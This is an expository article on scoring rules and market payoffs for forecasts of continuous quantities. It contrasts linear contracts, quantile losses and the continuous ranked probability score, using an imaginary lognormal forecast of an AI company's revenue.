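# Paying experts for forecasts of continuous quantities: linear payoffs, scoring rules and AI progress

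## Forecasts of quantities and ways to pay for them

A forecast of a quantity is a claim about a number that nobody knows yet, such as next year's rainfall in a river basin, the sales of a new drug or the revenue of a company. Firms, governments and research groups buy such forecasts. Some pay a flat fee, some give a prize for the closest guess, and others let forecasters trade contracts whose value depends on the outcome. The form of payment matters because it determines which answer pays best, and a forecaster who wants the money will give that answer. Progress in artificial intelligence has become a regular subject of such forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, analyses a survey in which people tried to predict that year's progress.

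### Point estimates and distributions

A point estimate, such as "revenue will be 10 billion dollars", gives one number and no uncertainty. A distribution spreads probability over all the values the quantity might take. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should be distributions because the future is uncertain. He grants that many situations still call for a single number, whether for a decision, a market mechanism, a reporting requirement or tradition.

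The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025) for eight days in February 2025, and nine forecasters took part. Their combined forecast for the end of 2025 had a median of 18.2 billion dollars, with a quarter of the probability below 13.8 billion and a quarter above 26.2 billion. They also gave about a 5% chance to a total under 5 billion and nearly as much to a total over 40 billion. The median alone does not show that the forecasters took either extreme seriously, or that the upper quartile was almost twice as far from the median as the lower quartile.

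From here on, we use a simpler, imaginary case. A forecaster is predicting an AI company's revenue next year, in billions of dollars. Her forecast is a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve, so she thinks revenue above 20, double the median, is exactly as likely as revenue below 5, half the median. A standard deviation of 1 is wide, giving revenue only about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

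Quantiles describe such a distribution compactly. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The forecaster's 10% quantile is about 2.8 and her 90% quantile about 36, so she gives an 80% chance to the range between them. If someone then asks for her "best guess", she has at least three candidates:

| Candidate | Meaning | Value in the example ($bn) | Chance that revenue is higher |
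|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the likeliest value, where the distribution peaks | 3.7 | 84% |
| Median | the 50% quantile | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | the average of all possible values, weighted by probability | 16.5 | 31% |

The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution is lopsided. Revenue cannot fall below zero but might reach 50 or 100 billion, so probability is concentrated at low values and declines slowly at high ones. The mode is 3.7 because probability is densest there. A band one billion wide around 3.7 holds about 6.5% of the probability, compared with 4% around 10 and 2% around 16.5. The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, while the mean also depends on the size of the large outcomes. If the forecaster learned that the best 5% of outcomes, all above roughly 52, would each be twice as large as she had thought, her mean would rise from 16.5 to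 about 20.8, but her mode and median would not change.

Any of the three could be called "best". Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), quoted by Gneiting, point out that people who ask for predictions of profits or growth seldom define the word. One respondent may then report a mean, another a median or a mode, and a third some other quantile because he worries more about misses in one direction. In the example, two people with identical beliefs could answer 3.7 and 16.5 because of this ambiguity alone.

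### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration, one of two respects in which a distribution can be good or bad, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a calibrated forecaster who announces a 90% chance of snow on many days and sees snow on 90% of them. For quantities, 80% ranges should contain the truth about 80% of the time. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of calibration or its absence. Revenue of 40 would fall outside the forecaster's 80% range of 2.8 to 36, but she should expect such a miss in one case out of five.

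Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast and does not depend on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated. Either quality is easy to get alone. A smoothed record of past July 4 temperatures in Seattle is calibrated by construction as a forecast for the next July 4, but it is often too broad to be very useful. A point estimate, read literally as a distribution, is perfectly sharp because it puts all the probability on a single number, but a continuous quantity will almost never equal that number exactly.

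### Scoring rules

To reward these qualities, a buyer needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number, which the buyer can pay out as money. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report of the forecaster's beliefs gives her the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The expected score is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by her own probabilities. The definition assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about the average payment and so values a coin flip for 100 dollars the same as a certain 50 dollars.

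Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology turned it into a systematic way of assessing forecasts in the 1970s, and Savage used it in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

A poorly chosen payment formula can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on reasoning under uncertainty, describes a natural but poor formula under which a meteorologist who reports probability p of rain receives p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it does not. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, her expected payment in dollars is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which increases with p. She earns 58 cents on average if she reports her true belief, but 70 cents if she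 claims that rain is certain.

The quadratic score fixes this. It pays the meteorologist one dollar minus the square of the difference between her report and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% earns her 79 cents on average, while reporting 100% still earns 70. No report earns her more on average than the honest one.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing between forecasters. Suppose it rains on 70% of such days, and the meteorologist reports 70% while a rival reports 90%, each sincerely. The quadratic score pays the meteorologist an average of 79 cents a day and the rival 75. The payment of p or 1 − p gives the meteorologist 58 cents and the rival 66, so a buyer who ranked the two by their earnings would keep the overconfident rival.

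Scores for point estimates raise a similar problem. A single number cannot convey a whole belief, so a score can at most make one feature of the belief, such as the mean or the median, the best thing to report. Gneiting simulated what happens when the score and the reported feature do not match. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a "statistician", who knew the process and reported the true mean for each day, with a "pessimist", who reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist did slightly better under the absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, with an average of 0.96 against 0.97.

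The statistician knew more than the pessimist but reported the mean, which minimizes expected squared error. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation it was less than half the mean. When a forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician reported the median, the average absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that a buyer should either tell forecasters the score beforehand or ask for a specific feature, such as the mean or median, and use a score that fits it.

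Ordinary business practice often does neither. In one survey of firms that he cites, 52% of respondents judged forecasts by the absolute percentage error, the size of the miss as a share of the outcome. This measure favours severe underestimates, since a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Applied to the imaginary company, his formula gives a best report of about 3.7, little more than a third of the median. (That this equals the mode is an accident of the lognormal shape.)

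### Three payoffs called "linear"

The word "linear" causes much confusion in this subject, because people apply it to payments that have little in common.

A payoff can be linear in the outcome. The standard instrument is an asset that pays a fixed sum per unit of the outcome, for example one dollar for each billion dollars of revenue. Here, "linear contract" means only this asset. *Prediction markets*, a textbook chapter that follows a classification by Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), calls it an index contract. The forecaster reveals her opinion through the price at which she is willing to trade, without filing a report. A linear contract rewards her for getting the mean right. In the example, her mean of 16.5 billion dollars makes the contract worth 16.50 dollars to her.

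A payoff can also be linear in the error, the distance between the report and the outcome. The buyer might start from a fixed fee and deduct one dollar for each billion by which the forecaster misses in either direction. This payment rewards her for reporting her median, 10.

A payoff can also be linear in the reported probability. The forecaster divides 100% among possible values, such as bands one billion wide, and earns a sum proportional to the share she gave the band where revenue ends up. She expects to earn the most by putting all 100% on the most likely value, near 3.7, however uncertain she is. Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge that this score is intuitively appealing but show that it is not proper. Strictly proper rules for whole distributions include the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the log score.

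One forecaster with one set of beliefs would answer 16.5, 10 or 3.7, depending on which "linear" payment the buyer meant. These payments are easy to confuse because most introductions to the subject begin with yes/no events, where the differences are hard to see. The meteorologist's payment of p or 1 − p is linear in the probability she reports and also in her error, since it equals one dollar minus the distance between her report and the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules* sets the same result as an exercise about the absolute error, in which the best report is 0 or 1 unless the chance is exactly even.

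A contract that pays one dollar if it rains is linear in the outcome. Its fair price to the meteorologist is 70 cents, which matches her true probability of rain. We can work out her entire distribution from that price, because the remaining 30% must be her probability of no rain. We can't do this for revenue, because a price of 16.50 dollars fits the lognormal forecast but also fits many narrower and wider distributions with the same mean.

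There is a reasonable case that a payoff that grows with the outcome rewards calibrated distributions over point estimates. The mean of a lopsided quantity depends on rare, large outcomes, so a forecaster who has thought through the whole range is more likely to get it right than one who has settled on a typical value. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) makes a related claim that scores suited to the feature of the distribution forecasters are asked to report reward truthful numbers drawn from "carefully considered predictive distributions".

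But a payment may reward the thinking behind a number without rewarding forecasters for disclosing a distribution or getting its width right. The stricter test is to compare two forecasters who give the same mean, one with a calibrated range around it and the other with no range, and check whether the first is ever paid more.

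## What a payoff proportional to the outcome rewards

A buyer who wants to know the imaginary company's revenue might offer the forecaster a stake in it, say one dollar for every billion the company earns. The forecaster's payment would then depend only on the revenue, so she would have no reason to prefer one report over another. Given her beliefs, she expects about 16.50 dollars whether she reports 10, 16.5 or 400, or leaves the form blank. The stake might also tempt her to push revenue up if she can, and a later section covers this problem.

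A linear contract pays the same dollar per billion, but she has to pay a price for each contract and chooses how many to buy or sell. Her beliefs affect her earnings only through that choice.

### Trading up to the mean

Suppose someone offers to buy or sell a single contract at 12 dollars. If the forecaster buys, she ends up with the revenue in dollars minus 12. Her expected gain is her mean for the revenue minus the price, which is 16.49 − 12, or 4.49 dollars. If she sells, she expects to lose the same amount. Only the mean of her distribution affects these expectations, so a risk-neutral trader buys whenever the price is below her mean and sells whenever it is above. Ruberry (2013), in a doctoral thesis also called *Prediction markets*, tests whether a price is meaningful by asking whether a trader who values the asset differently from the market should expect to profit by trading it.

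But if the forecaster buys at a fixed price of 12, an observer learns only that her mean is above 12, not by how much. A risk-neutral trader would want as many contracts as she could get at that price, however far above 12 her mean was. The price has to move as she trades for an observer to find her mean. Suppose a market maker, a person or program that is always ready to trade, raises the price by 50 cents for each contract she buys and lowers it by 50 cents for each one she sells. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the price moves smoothly and she can trade fractions of a contract.

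Starting from 12 dollars, she keeps buying until the price reaches her mean of 16.49, which takes about 9 contracts. The average price is 14.24 dollars, halfway between the first price and the last. She pays about 128 dollars in total for contracts she values at 148, so she expects a profit of about 20 dollars. She would expect less if she stopped sooner, because she would miss contracts priced below her mean, or if she kept buying, because the extra contracts would cost more than she thinks they are worth.

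Now suppose she has the same beliefs but trades using her median, 10, as her forecast. The opening price of 12 looks too high to her, so she sells 4 contracts and brings the price down to 10. She collects 44 dollars, an average of 11 per contract. But by her own beliefs the mean outcome is 16.49, so she should expect to pay out 4 times that, or about 66 dollars, when the revenue figure comes in. Her expected loss from trading on the median is about 22 dollars.

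By her forecast, selling loses money on average but makes a profit more often than buying does. The 4 contracts sold at an average of 11 make money if revenue is below 11, which she thinks has a 54% chance. The 9 contracts bought at an average of 14.24 make money only if revenue is above 14.24, and she gives that a 36% chance. The seller can gain at most 44 dollars, while revenue of 52, which is near her 95% quantile, would cost her 164. If she disliked such gambles, she would buy fewer than 9 contracts, and the price would stop short of her mean. A later section covers how people behave in laboratory experiments with payoffs like these.

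### Hanson's pair of assets

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson describes linear contracts that a bank could issue without risk. In his example, x is a party's share of the vote, which must lie between zero and one. The bank sells a pair of assets for one dollar, one that pays $x and one that pays $1 − x. Together they pay exactly one dollar whatever the vote. The buyer can then sell either asset. If the one that pays $x trades at 52 cents, Hanson reads this as a market estimate that the average of x is 0.52.

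The pairing keeps the two prices summing to about a dollar. If "pays $x" cost 52 cents and its partner 45, anyone could buy both for 97 cents and collect a dollar. The pairing also lets a trader who thinks 52 cents is too much for "pays $x" buy "pays $1 − x" for 48 cents, which is the most she can lose.

Revenue has no natural upper limit, so it needs rescaling first. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) picks a floor and a ceiling and defines a new variable, x, that is zero at or below the floor, one at or above the ceiling, and rises linearly between them. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 40 billion dollars, revenue of 10 billion makes x equal 0.25. The forecaster would value "pays $x" at about 35 cents and "pays $(1 − x)" at about 65 cents. Multiplying 0.35 by 40 billion dollars gives about 14 billion, which is less than her mean of 16.5 billion because x counts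 any revenue above the ceiling as 40 billion.

Hanson's 2007 paper proposes "futarchy", a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and markets estimate which policies would raise it. Traders would exchange assets that pay in proportion to measured welfare, and the exchange would cancel any trade conditional on a policy that the government did not adopt. The price would estimate average welfare given the policy. A policy would become law if estimated welfare were clearly higher with it than without it. This rule compares only two averages, so the mean is the right thing to ask about.

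Reading a price as an average also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to traders in every outcome, as Hanson notes for the simpler case of a yes/no contract. Someone whose savings would vanish if the company failed might pay extra for an asset that pays in that event, so her price would reflect her need for money as well as her beliefs.

### From a rising price to a quadratic score

The market maker's price schedule contains a scoring rule. Let p be the price when the forecaster arrives, r the price at which she stops, and y the revenue. Each contract moves the price by half a dollar, so she buys 2(r − p) contracts, at an average price of (r + p)/2. Her profit in dollars is

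2(r − p) × [y − (r + p)/2] = (2ry − r²) − (2py − p²) = (y − p)² − (y − r)².

She has no control over p or y, so by choosing when to stop, she is in effect reporting r and receiving the score 2ry − r². This score equals minus the squared error plus y², which her report cannot affect. If p is 12 and r is 16.49, she earns about 231 dollars if revenue turns out to be 40 and loses about 83 dollars if it is 5.

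Under her beliefs, her expected profit is (m − p)² − (m − r)², where m is her mean. The variance of revenue, which measures the spread of her distribution, adds the same amount to both expected squared errors, so it cancels. With m at 16.49 and p at 12, stopping at the mean earns 4.49², or 20 dollars. Stopping at the median subtracts 6.49², or 42 dollars, from that amount, which gives the loss of 22 dollars.

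The formula also shows that the incentive is weak close to the right answer. Misjudging the mean by 1 billion costs the expert one dollar out of twenty, while misjudging it by 4 billion costs her sixteen. A buyer who wants more careful work can make the price move less with each contract. If it moved by 5 cents per contract, the expert would buy about 90 contracts, and the dollar amounts above would be ten times as large.

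Hanson's market scoring rule uses the same subtraction. Each participant receives the score of her own report minus the score of the report before it. Suppose a second trader then moves the forecaster's price from 16.49 down to 14, and revenue turns out to be 10. The forecaster loses 38 dollars and the second trader gains 26. The market maker keeps the remaining 12, which is the difference between the scores of the opening price of 12 and the closing price of 14. The amount the sponsor pays therefore depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people traded. With one participant, the rule is an ordinary scoring rule plus a constant she cannot influence, so it works even with too few people for a normal market.

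*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (July 2026) uses the same comparison to define success. By its definition, a forecaster outperforms the market if her expected score, under the true probabilities, is higher than the score of the market consensus. Nobody observes the true probabilities, so in practice the comparison has to rely on scores averaged over many markets.

### The general form

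The quadratic score is one member of a large family. Take any strictly convex function G, meaning a curve that bends upward everywhere, and let φ(y) be whatever the contract pays at outcome y. The score is

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r) × (φ(y) − r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. This is the height, at the point φ(y), of the straight line that touches the curve at r. The average height of a straight line over many points is its height at their average, so the forecaster's expected score is the height of the line at the mean of φ(y). An upward-bending curve lies above all its tangent lines except where they touch. She gets the highest expected score by choosing the line that touches the curve at the mean, which she does by reporting the mean.

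Setting G(r) = r² and φ(y) = y recovers 2ry − r². At her mean of 16.49, the curve G has a height of 271.8 and its tangent at 10 has a height of 229.7. The gap of 42, known as a Bregman divergence, is the expected payoff she gave up by trading on the median.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* credits the link between honest scoring and convex curves, in the version for whole probability distributions, to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Savage's work, including his 1971 paper, extended it to longer lists of possible outcomes. In *A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2012) proved that every scoring rule that makes the mean the best report has the form above, apart from terms that the report cannot change. (Their "linear property" is any average of a payoff and is unrelated to a penalty linear in the error.) They also proved that these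 rules are equivalent to automated market makers.

Frongillo (2012) stated in a talk that when a trader moves the price, her profit equals the drop in a Bregman loss between the old price and the new one. Markets and scoring rules for means therefore correspond one to one. A buyer with a single expert can pay her 2ry − r² or let her trade against the rising price, and a risk-neutral expert will aim for the same number either way.

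Frongillo contrasted squared loss with a logarithmic loss and pointed out that both reward the mean but measure error very differently. For revenue, a logarithmic curve would raise the price by a constant percentage with each contract, about 4% if the price initially rose as fast as before. The forecaster would then buy 7.6 contracts and expect to earn 18 dollars. She would still stop buying when the price reached 16.49. If she traded on her median, she would expect to lose 24 dollars. The curve affects how much money is at stake at each price, but no curve would make her reveal anything beyond her mean.

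*An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) examined markets built from scores for the mode, the median, other quantiles and the mean of a forecaster's distribution. All of these scores can reward honest reports, but the markets differ in whether a trader can close out her position. In the market for a mean, every position is a number of contracts plus some cash, so a forecaster who holds 9 contracts can sell 9 at the current price and be left with a fixed sum.

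In a market that scores reports by their absolute error, and so rewards the median, traders cannot always cancel an earlier position with a later trade. A trader who has moved the report from 12 to 10 gains 2 dollars if revenue is below 10 and loses 2 if it is above 12, and the payoff slopes between those points. If the report has since moved to 30, every available trade has a payoff that bends at 30, so none can exactly cancel a position whose payoff bends at 10 and 12. Frongillo and Waggoner proved that no market for a median or any other quantile lets traders reliably improve their worst case with a later trade. For outcomes with finitely many possible values, they also showed that any market in which traders can always sell out at a reasonable price must be closely related to a market in averages. The mean therefore has an advantage in trading that has little to do with whether it is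 the most useful summary of a forecast.

### Does the contract favour a calibrated distribution?

Ruberry uses the example of corn futures, contracts whose value depends on the later price of corn. The better a trader can predict that price, the more she expects to make, and he argues that such markets give the same incentives to gather information and predict accurately as a strictly proper scoring rule. The derivation above supports this claim for forecasts of the mean. A buyer who wants calibrated ranges needs to know whether it also holds for the whole distribution.

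In favour of the claim, neglecting the spread can be expensive. The best 10% of outcomes in the forecaster's distribution, those above 36 billion, account for 39% of her mean. Suppose careful thought would lead her to raise the standard deviation on the log scale from 1 to 1.5 and keep the median at 10. Her mean would rise from 16.5 to about 30.8, and she would buy about 38 contracts and expect to earn 353 dollars. If she skipped the extra thought and traded on 16.5, her expected profit under the wider distribution would be only 149 dollars. Ignoring the additional spread therefore costs her about 205 dollars, ten times what she expected to earn in the original example. A trader who stuck to the median of 10 would expect to lose 79 dollars, whereas a payment linear in the error would have rewarded a report of 10 under either distribution.

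But the linear contract rewards the extra thought only where it changes the mean. Suppose a rival is certain that revenue will be 16.49 billion dollars, the mean of the forecaster's distribution. Both buy the same 9 contracts at the same prices, and each expects to earn 20 dollars. If revenue is 40 billion, each earns 231 dollars, and if it is 5 billion, each loses 83. Over a long series of such forecasts, they would earn the same amount even if her 80% ranges contained the truth 80% of the time and the rival was almost always wrong.

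A third forecaster could earn the same amount with a median that is too low and a spread that is too wide. If her distribution has a median of 5.4 and a log standard deviation of 1.5, the two errors cancel and its mean is also 16.5. Only the mean determines her trade, so her payoff is the same even though she thinks revenue has a 66% chance of falling below 10, compared with the first forecaster's 50%.

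In one sense, the payment does reward calibration. Frongillo calls proper losses "well-calibrated" because, over many repetitions, the report with the lowest average loss matches what happened on average. For a coin, that report is its actual frequency of heads. For linear contracts on a hundred similar companies whose revenues average 16.5, the best single forecast to use for every company is 16.5. This is true whether the revenues all lie between 16 and 17 or most are near 5 and a few are above 100, so a buyer who cares about 80% ranges would learn nothing about them from a perfect record on the means.

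Traders also have little reason to look for information that wouldn't change their mean. Suppose the price already stands at 16.49 and the forecaster discovers that revenue will almost certainly land between 14 and 19, still with a mean of 16.49. This would be valuable to a lender worried about bankruptcy or to anyone planning for the worst, but her expected profit on every contract in this market is zero or less. If the news had moved her mean to 18, she could have expected to earn $2.28, even if it hadn't narrowed the range.

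One linear contract, then, reveals a mean and not a distribution.

### What caps and logarithms change

An uncapped linear contract exposes its sponsor to unlimited losses. In the example, if traders learn the revenue in advance and push the price to it, the market maker loses the square of the difference between the revenue and 12. Revenue of 100 would cost 88², or 7,744 dollars. A ceiling at 40 limits the loss to 28², or 784 dollars. Frongillo and Waggoner showed that, in general, a market in averages can limit the sponsor's loss only if the payoff itself has limits. Traders need a ceiling too, because anyone who sells an uncapped contract could owe any amount.

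However, a capped contract that pays one dollar per billion of revenue up to 40 billion, and 40 dollars for anything higher, rewards the mean of capped revenue. The cap lowers the forecaster's mean from 16.5 billion to about 14.0 billion, even though she gives revenue above 40 billion only an 8% chance. Starting from a price of 12 dollars, she would buy 4 contracts instead of 9, and her expected profit would fall from 20 dollars to about 4.

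More seriously for the central claim, the cap removes most of the reward for considering extreme outcomes. When the log standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, the capped mean rises only from 14.0 to 15.8, so overlooking the wider spread costs about 3 dollars instead of 205. A ceiling of 200 would preserve more of the difference, with capped means of 16.4 and 25.8, but the sponsor could then lose 35,344 dollars under the same price schedule. The extreme outcomes that make the mean informative about the tail also expose the sponsor to large losses.

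Paying on the logarithm of revenue is another way to limit the influence of large outcomes. In the general form, φ(y) becomes log y, and the forecaster reports the average of the logarithm. Her distribution is a bell curve on the log scale, centred at the logarithm of 10, so with natural logarithms she values the contract at 2.30 dollars. Converting back to revenue gives 10, her median. (For distributions that are lopsided even on the log scale, the converted value would differ from the median.) Raising her log standard deviation to 1.5 would not change the contract's price. A log contract also needs a floor, because the logarithm falls without limit as revenue approaches zero.

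Both changes make the price less sensitive to the largest outcomes. In the earlier example, doubling the best 5% of outcomes raised the plain mean to 20.8. The capped mean stays at 14.0, because those outcomes were all above the ceiling already, and the log contract's price, converted back from logs, rises from 10 to about 10.4. A buyer who expects a small chance of enormous revenue and wants the forecast to reflect it would lose that information under either change.

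One useful side effect of caps and logarithms is that they give different prices to forecasts that a plain linear contract prices the same. The following calculations show this for four forecasts with the same mean. All values are in billions of dollars, and the log contract's price is converted back to revenue.

| Forecast | 80% range | Linear contract | Capped at 40 | Log contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
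| Certain of 16.5 | 16.5 only | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Lognormal, median 14.5, log s.d. 0.5 | 7.7 to 27.6 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Lognormal, median 10, log s.d. 1 | 2.8 to 36 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 10 |
| Lognormal, median 5.4, log s.d. 1.5 | 0.8 to 37 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 5.4 |

Neither modified contract can measure the spread on its own. A capped price of 14.0 also fits someone who is certain of 14.0, and a log price equivalent to 10 fits someone who is certain of 10. A buyer who offers the plain and log contracts together can work out the spread if the forecast is lognormal. Prices of 16.5 and 10, for example, then fit only a log standard deviation of 1. Without that assumption, many distributions fit both prices.

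### Adding payoffs to recover more of the distribution

No scoring rule can pay for the variance directly from a single reported number, although that would be simpler. Frongillo and Waggoner give the general reason, which a small example illustrates. A forecaster who is certain of 5 has a variance of zero, and so does one who is certain of 15, so a rule that rewards honesty must make zero the best report in both cases. But then zero is also the best report for someone who thinks 5 and 15 are equally likely, even though her variance is 25, because her expected score for any report is the average of what that report would earn at 5 and at 15.

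A buyer can learn the variance from the prices of two contracts, one that pays revenue and one that pays revenue squared, because the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Frongillo notes that averages are "quite expressive", since the averages of higher powers of the outcome reveal more features of the distribution. In the example, the forecaster would value the squared contract at 739 dollars, which implies a standard deviation of 21.6 billion. However, about 76% of that price comes from the highest 10% of outcomes, so a modest disagreement about the tail would outweigh everything else. A cap would again limit the risk, but it would also change the quantity being estimated.

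Hanson offered more practical payoffs, which he called "sawtooth" assets. The designer picks several points along the scale and creates an asset for each. An asset pays a full dollar if the outcome lands on its point, and the payment falls in a straight line to zero at the neighbouring points. With points at 0, 10, 20 and 40 billion, if revenue is 12 billion, the asset for 10 pays 80 cents and the asset for 20 pays 20 cents. The last asset also pays the full dollar for any outcome above its point, and the four assets together always pay exactly one dollar.

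The forecaster would value these assets at about 24, 41, 21 and 14 cents. Someone certain that revenue will be 14.0 would agree with her on the price of the capped linear contract, but would value the assets at 0, 60, 40 and 0 cents. The two can now trade on their disagreement about the spread, which could not be seen from the single price of the linear contract. A trader who only has a view about the average can still trade on it, because 10 units of the asset for 10, 20 of the asset for 20 and 40 of the asset for 40 together make up the capped linear contract, which pays one dollar per billion up to 40. Threshold contracts, which pay a fixed sum if the outcome exceeds a stated value, divide up the scale in a similar way and are more common in real markets.

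Adding points can cost the sponsor more. Hanson points out that it lets the final report carry more information about the outcome, and under a market scoring rule the sponsor pays for that information. With points only at 0 and 40, the market is his original pair of assets, and the sponsor pays only for the capped mean. Each point added between them lets traders earn money by correcting one more part of the distribution.

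## How payoffs linear in the error can reward a whole distribution

A linear contract pays a forecaster with a calibrated range no more than a rival who is certain of the same mean. A buyer who wants the range can instead deduct money for errors. Deducting the same amount for each billion of error rewards only the median. If the buyer deducts at different rates for forecasts that are too high and too low, the best report is another quantile. Averaging these deductions over all the quantiles rewards the whole distribution.

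### From the median to any quantile

Suppose the flat deduction is one dollar per billion of error and the forecaster is considering a report of 12. Lowering the report slightly saves her money if revenue ends up below it and costs her the same amount if revenue ends up above it. She gives revenue a 57% chance of falling below 12 and a 43% chance of exceeding it, so a slightly lower report saves her 14 cents per billion on average. At 8, a slightly higher report saves her 18 cents per billion on average.

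Write F(r) for her probability that revenue is at most r. Raising the report by a small amount d changes her expected deduction by

d × F(r) − d × (1 − F(r)) = d × (2F(r) − 1).

This is negative when F(r) is below one half and positive when F(r) is above one half, so the expected deduction is smallest at the median, 10. She loses 11.26 dollars on average if she reports the median, compared with 12.63 if she reports her mean. The size of the largest outcomes doesn't affect her choice, because a slightly higher report saves her the same few cents whether revenue is 50 or 500.

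Now let the buyer charge α dollars per billion when revenue is above the report and 1 − α dollars when it is below. Raising the report by d changes the expected deduction by

d × (1 − α) × F(r) − d × α × (1 − F(r)) = d × (F(r) − α),

and the best report is the value at which F(r) equals α. Statisticians call this charge the quantile loss. To get the 90% quantile, the buyer charges 90 cents per billion when revenue is higher than the report and 10 cents when it is lower. The forecaster then reports 36 and expects to lose 4.77 dollars. If she reported her median, she would expect to lose 8.22.

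In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) call this the "newsboy problem". A newsboy who buys papers for 25 cents and sells them for a dollar loses 75 cents of profit on each paper he is short and 25 cents on each one left over, so he should order the 75% quantile of demand.

Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, shows that a buyer can't elicit an honest 90% quantile by scoring the forecaster as if she had given a 90% chance that revenue would be below her number. With a squared-error penalty, she loses 0.01 if revenue is below her number and 0.81 if it is above. Her expected penalty is 0.09 if she honestly answers 36, but about 0.01 if she answers 10,000, because revenue is almost certain to be lower.

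### Adding up the quantiles

Suppose the forecaster hands over a whole distribution, and the buyer then picks a quantile level at random and charges her the quantile loss at that level. She does not know which level the buyer will pick, so she does best to make every quantile honest. Her payment would depend on the luck of the draw, though, and Matheson and Winkler remove that luck by charging the average over all levels. Twice this average is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

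CRPS = ∫₀¹ 2 × (quantile loss at level α) dα.

Doubling makes a point estimate's score equal its absolute error. All the quantiles of a point estimate are the same number, and the rates 2α and 2(1 − α) both average one over the levels, so each unit of error adds one unit to the score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets a buyer compare point estimates and distributions directly, in the units of the quantity.

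The rest of the example measures errors on the natural-log scale, where missing by a factor of two in either direction counts as 0.69. The forecaster could report her honest distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, or a narrower one with a standard deviation of 0.3, or she could put all the probability on $10 billion. All three reports have a median of $10 billion. The calculation below shows their quantile losses at five levels if revenue turns out to be $30 billion, with quantiles in billions of dollars.

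| Level | Honest quantile | Loss | Narrow quantile | Loss | Point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.24 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 5.9 | 0.49 | 8.5 | 0.38 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 16.9 | 0.40 | 11.7 | 0.66 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 36 | 0.02 | 14.7 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Twice the average | | 0.68 | | 0.95 | | 1.10 |

The honest forecast loses a little at the low levels, where its quantiles are far below 30, and gains much more at the high ones. Using every level instead of five gives 0.67, 0.93 and 1.10, so five levels give a close approximation. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) approximates the CRPS in this way from the available levels. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model that predicts from tables of data, joins neighbouring quantiles with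 straight lines and calculates each segment's contribution exactly.

The unequal rates are necessary because, if the buyer charged the plain absolute error at every level, the forecaster would report her median at every level, which amounts to a point estimate. Gneiting and Raftery show that a score that averages the squared distance between the outcome and each quantile also rewards a point estimate, this time at the mean. In the example, the honest distribution would have an expected penalty of 2 under that score, and the point would have an expected penalty of 1.

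### The same score from yes/no thresholds

Matheson and Winkler also built scores for distributions out of yes/no forecasts. A distribution implies a probability for every threshold. For the event that revenue is at most 20 billion, the honest forecast implies 76% and the narrow one 99%. The Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared error of a probability, applies to each of these. If revenue turns out to be 30, the event did not happen, and the penalties are 0.57 and 0.98. At a threshold of 50 the narrow forecast does better, but only by 0.003. Adding up the Brier scores over all thresholds u gives the CRPS again:

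CRPS = ∫ (F(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du,

where y is the outcome and 1{y ≤ u} equals one if the outcome is at most u and zero otherwise. The point estimate is completely wrong at every threshold between 10 and 30 and completely right everywhere else. Its CRPS is therefore the length of that stretch, which is 1.10 on the log scale.

The quantile and threshold calculations agree because they add up the same small losses in a different order. We can imagine one investor for each combination of a level α and a threshold u. She bets that revenue will be on the same side of u as the forecast's α quantile. She loses α if she bet on "below" and revenue is above u, and 1 − α if she bet on "above" and revenue is below u.

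For a given level, investors with thresholds between the quantile and the outcome lose, and their losses add up to the quantile loss. For a given threshold u below the outcome, investors with levels up to F(u) lose, and their losses add up to F(u)²/2, half the Brier score. The losses for a threshold above the outcome also add up to half the Brier score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives both versions from one double integral of this kind.

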